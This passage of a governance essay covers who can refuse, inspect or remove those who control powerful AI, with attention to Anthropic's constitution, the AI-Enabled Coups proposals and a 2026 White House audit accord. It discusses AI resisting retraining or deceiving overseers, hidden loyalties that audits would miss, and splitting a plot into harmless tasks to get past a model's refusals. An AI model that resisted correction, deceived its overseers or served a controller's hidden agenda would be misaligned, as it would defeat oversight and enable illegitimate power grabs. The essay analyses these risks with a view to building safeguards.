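One reply was that there may be a limit to how bad a world can be for somebody, in which case escalating a threat would eventually stop working. That would limit the concessions won by threats, but they could still be very large. Another suggestion was to rule out any world that contains people who don't consent to being there. Cederborg doubted that this would satisfy fanatics who would consider an AI unethical if it left any heretic unpunished.

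He proposes instead that a wish about what happens to another person should count only if it is for that person's good, or if that person approves of counting it. The cruel delegate's wish to torture would then count for nothing and couldn't be traded. Many constitutions similarly protect rights such as freedom from torture from ordinary politics. His rule wouldn't stop an inquisitor who sincerely believed that torture was good for heretics, unless it used the heretics' own idea of their good.

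Cederborg's result counts against one way of sharing control, but ordinary majority voting doesn't have the same flaw, because one hateful person in a hundred would be outvoted. A hateful majority would still win, which is why Madison wanted safeguards beyond voting.

### Who could refuse an order

People inside AI companies can currently refuse a task or tell others about it. Suppose 100 engineers have to work on a project to make an AI secretly loyal to their boss, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

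Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of holders chosen in the same way. If 100 copies do the work instead, they are likely to make the same choice, so a 5% chance that the model objects means about a 5% chance that any of them does.

Developers can try to raise that 5%. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. It reasons that people who wanted to seize power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of those others. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, can be held to account by others, and is acting openly.

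A model that refused reliably would be a better safeguard than frightened employees. But its refusals would depend on the information it was given, so a would-be dictator could divide a plot into harmless-looking tasks, or tell the model that a court had approved them. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

The company also asks Claude not to deceive its overseers or resist retraining, even when it disagrees with them. This seems wise while nobody can verify an AI's values, because an AI that fought its developers for good reasons would be hard to tell from one that fought them for bad ones. But it means someone with enough control over training could remove the refusals. Herd's preference for an AI that people can correct therefore conflicts with the hope that the AI will stop a bad controller. The best way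 to reduce this conflict is probably to have the model accept correction only through a procedure that requires several people's approval.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes proposals along these lines. It recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, have experts check the models for hidden loyalties, and be open about how they use their own systems. Developers should also share the most dangerous abilities with several independent bodies, so that no one group has them alone. The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and require it to obey the law over any individual's orders.

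A military that uses AI systems from two suppliers would be harder to take over than one that runs a million copies of the same model. But the proposals depend largely on company heads and politicians limiting their own future power. The three argue that most of those people have a selfish reason to agree now, because none of them knows who will be able to seize power later. That reason will disappear for anyone who gets clearly ahead.

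Davidson notes that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He also worries about elected leaders who remove the checks on themselves. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won power. Over the following decades, he and his successors dismantled its checks, with considerable public support at the start. An AI trained to refuse illegitimate orders might have helped Chávez, because each early step came from an elected president.

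### Who could inspect

Most of the new arrangements of 2026 concern inspection. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies that signed the White House accord in September promised four layers of it. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to access computer systems without permission. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

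The accord is one page long and has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order in which the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and administration officials agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, and promised minimum standards for their internal controls by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards for them to apply.

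The companies also choose their own auditors, and the government has set no common method. Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of an auditing firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this work or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and announce a good result. Desai's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

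An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and their factories then polluted less. Madison would have expected this, since he thought people couldn't be independent of those who controlled their pay.

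AI companies could copy this arrangement fairly easily by paying into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Far fewer people can audit a leading AI model than can measure smoke, so some auditors would still be people who had worked for the companies they inspected, or who hoped to.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could see more than visiting ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators present during training might notice a secret project that left no trace in the finished product. But they might also come to see things as their hosts do. American bank supervisors have long stationed staff at the largest banks, and a review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found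 that its examiners had been too deferential to the bankers.

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A legal duty, such as the one in Illinois' audit law, is harder to escape, though it raises the same questions about who pays the auditor and who acts on the findings.

A more basic limitation is that the accord doesn't check who controls the company. Its controls are meant to catch an AI that attacks computer systems or helps make weapons, and they test whether the company has its models under control. A model that perfectly obeyed a power-hungry chief executive, and never touched a system without that person's permission, could pass every test on Business Standard's list. To detect that danger, auditors would have to test models for hidden loyalties, and find out who can change a model's training and what the company's computers are being used for.

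### Who could reverse a decision or remove the controller

Inspection is useful only if somebody can act on what the inspectors find. The arrangements of 2026 add very little power of that kind:

| Arrangement | Who gains the power to refuse | Who gains the power to inspect | Who gains the power to reverse or remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained to refuse power grabs | The model, until someone retrains it | Nobody | Nobody |
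| Embedded evaluators | Nobody | Outside evaluators | Nobody |
| White House accord | Nobody | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's own board can demand repairs |
| Legally required audits | Nobody | An auditor | The state, as far as it enforces the law |

The board committee is the most promising entry in the last column, because a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's directors used that power in 2023, but the chief executive they dismissed was back within four days. A committee would be stronger if it could also order the engineers to stop a training run, and if the company's AI systems followed its instructions over the chief executive's.

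In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, the force is also meant to keep America ahead of other countries in AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, after critics had complained for years that the promoters were neglecting safety.

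A stronger government regulator that could stop a company's AI would be a real check on its chief executive. But if its officials could also direct the AI, they might become the controllers themselves, and the president who appointed them would then need checking more than any chief executive. Madison would give one body the power to halt a system and another the power to give it orders, with different people appointing each. A court could have the final say when the two bodies disagreed.

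As of December 2026, nobody has built anything like this. The companies still design the models, choose the auditors and appoint the directors who read the reports. For now, the main protections against a bad controller are competition between the companies, their dependence on thousands of employees who can quit or talk to journalists, and governments' police and soldiers, who don't take orders from an AI company. Most of those protections would weaken if AI took over the employees' and soldiers' work, so people who want new checks have to put them in place before that happens.
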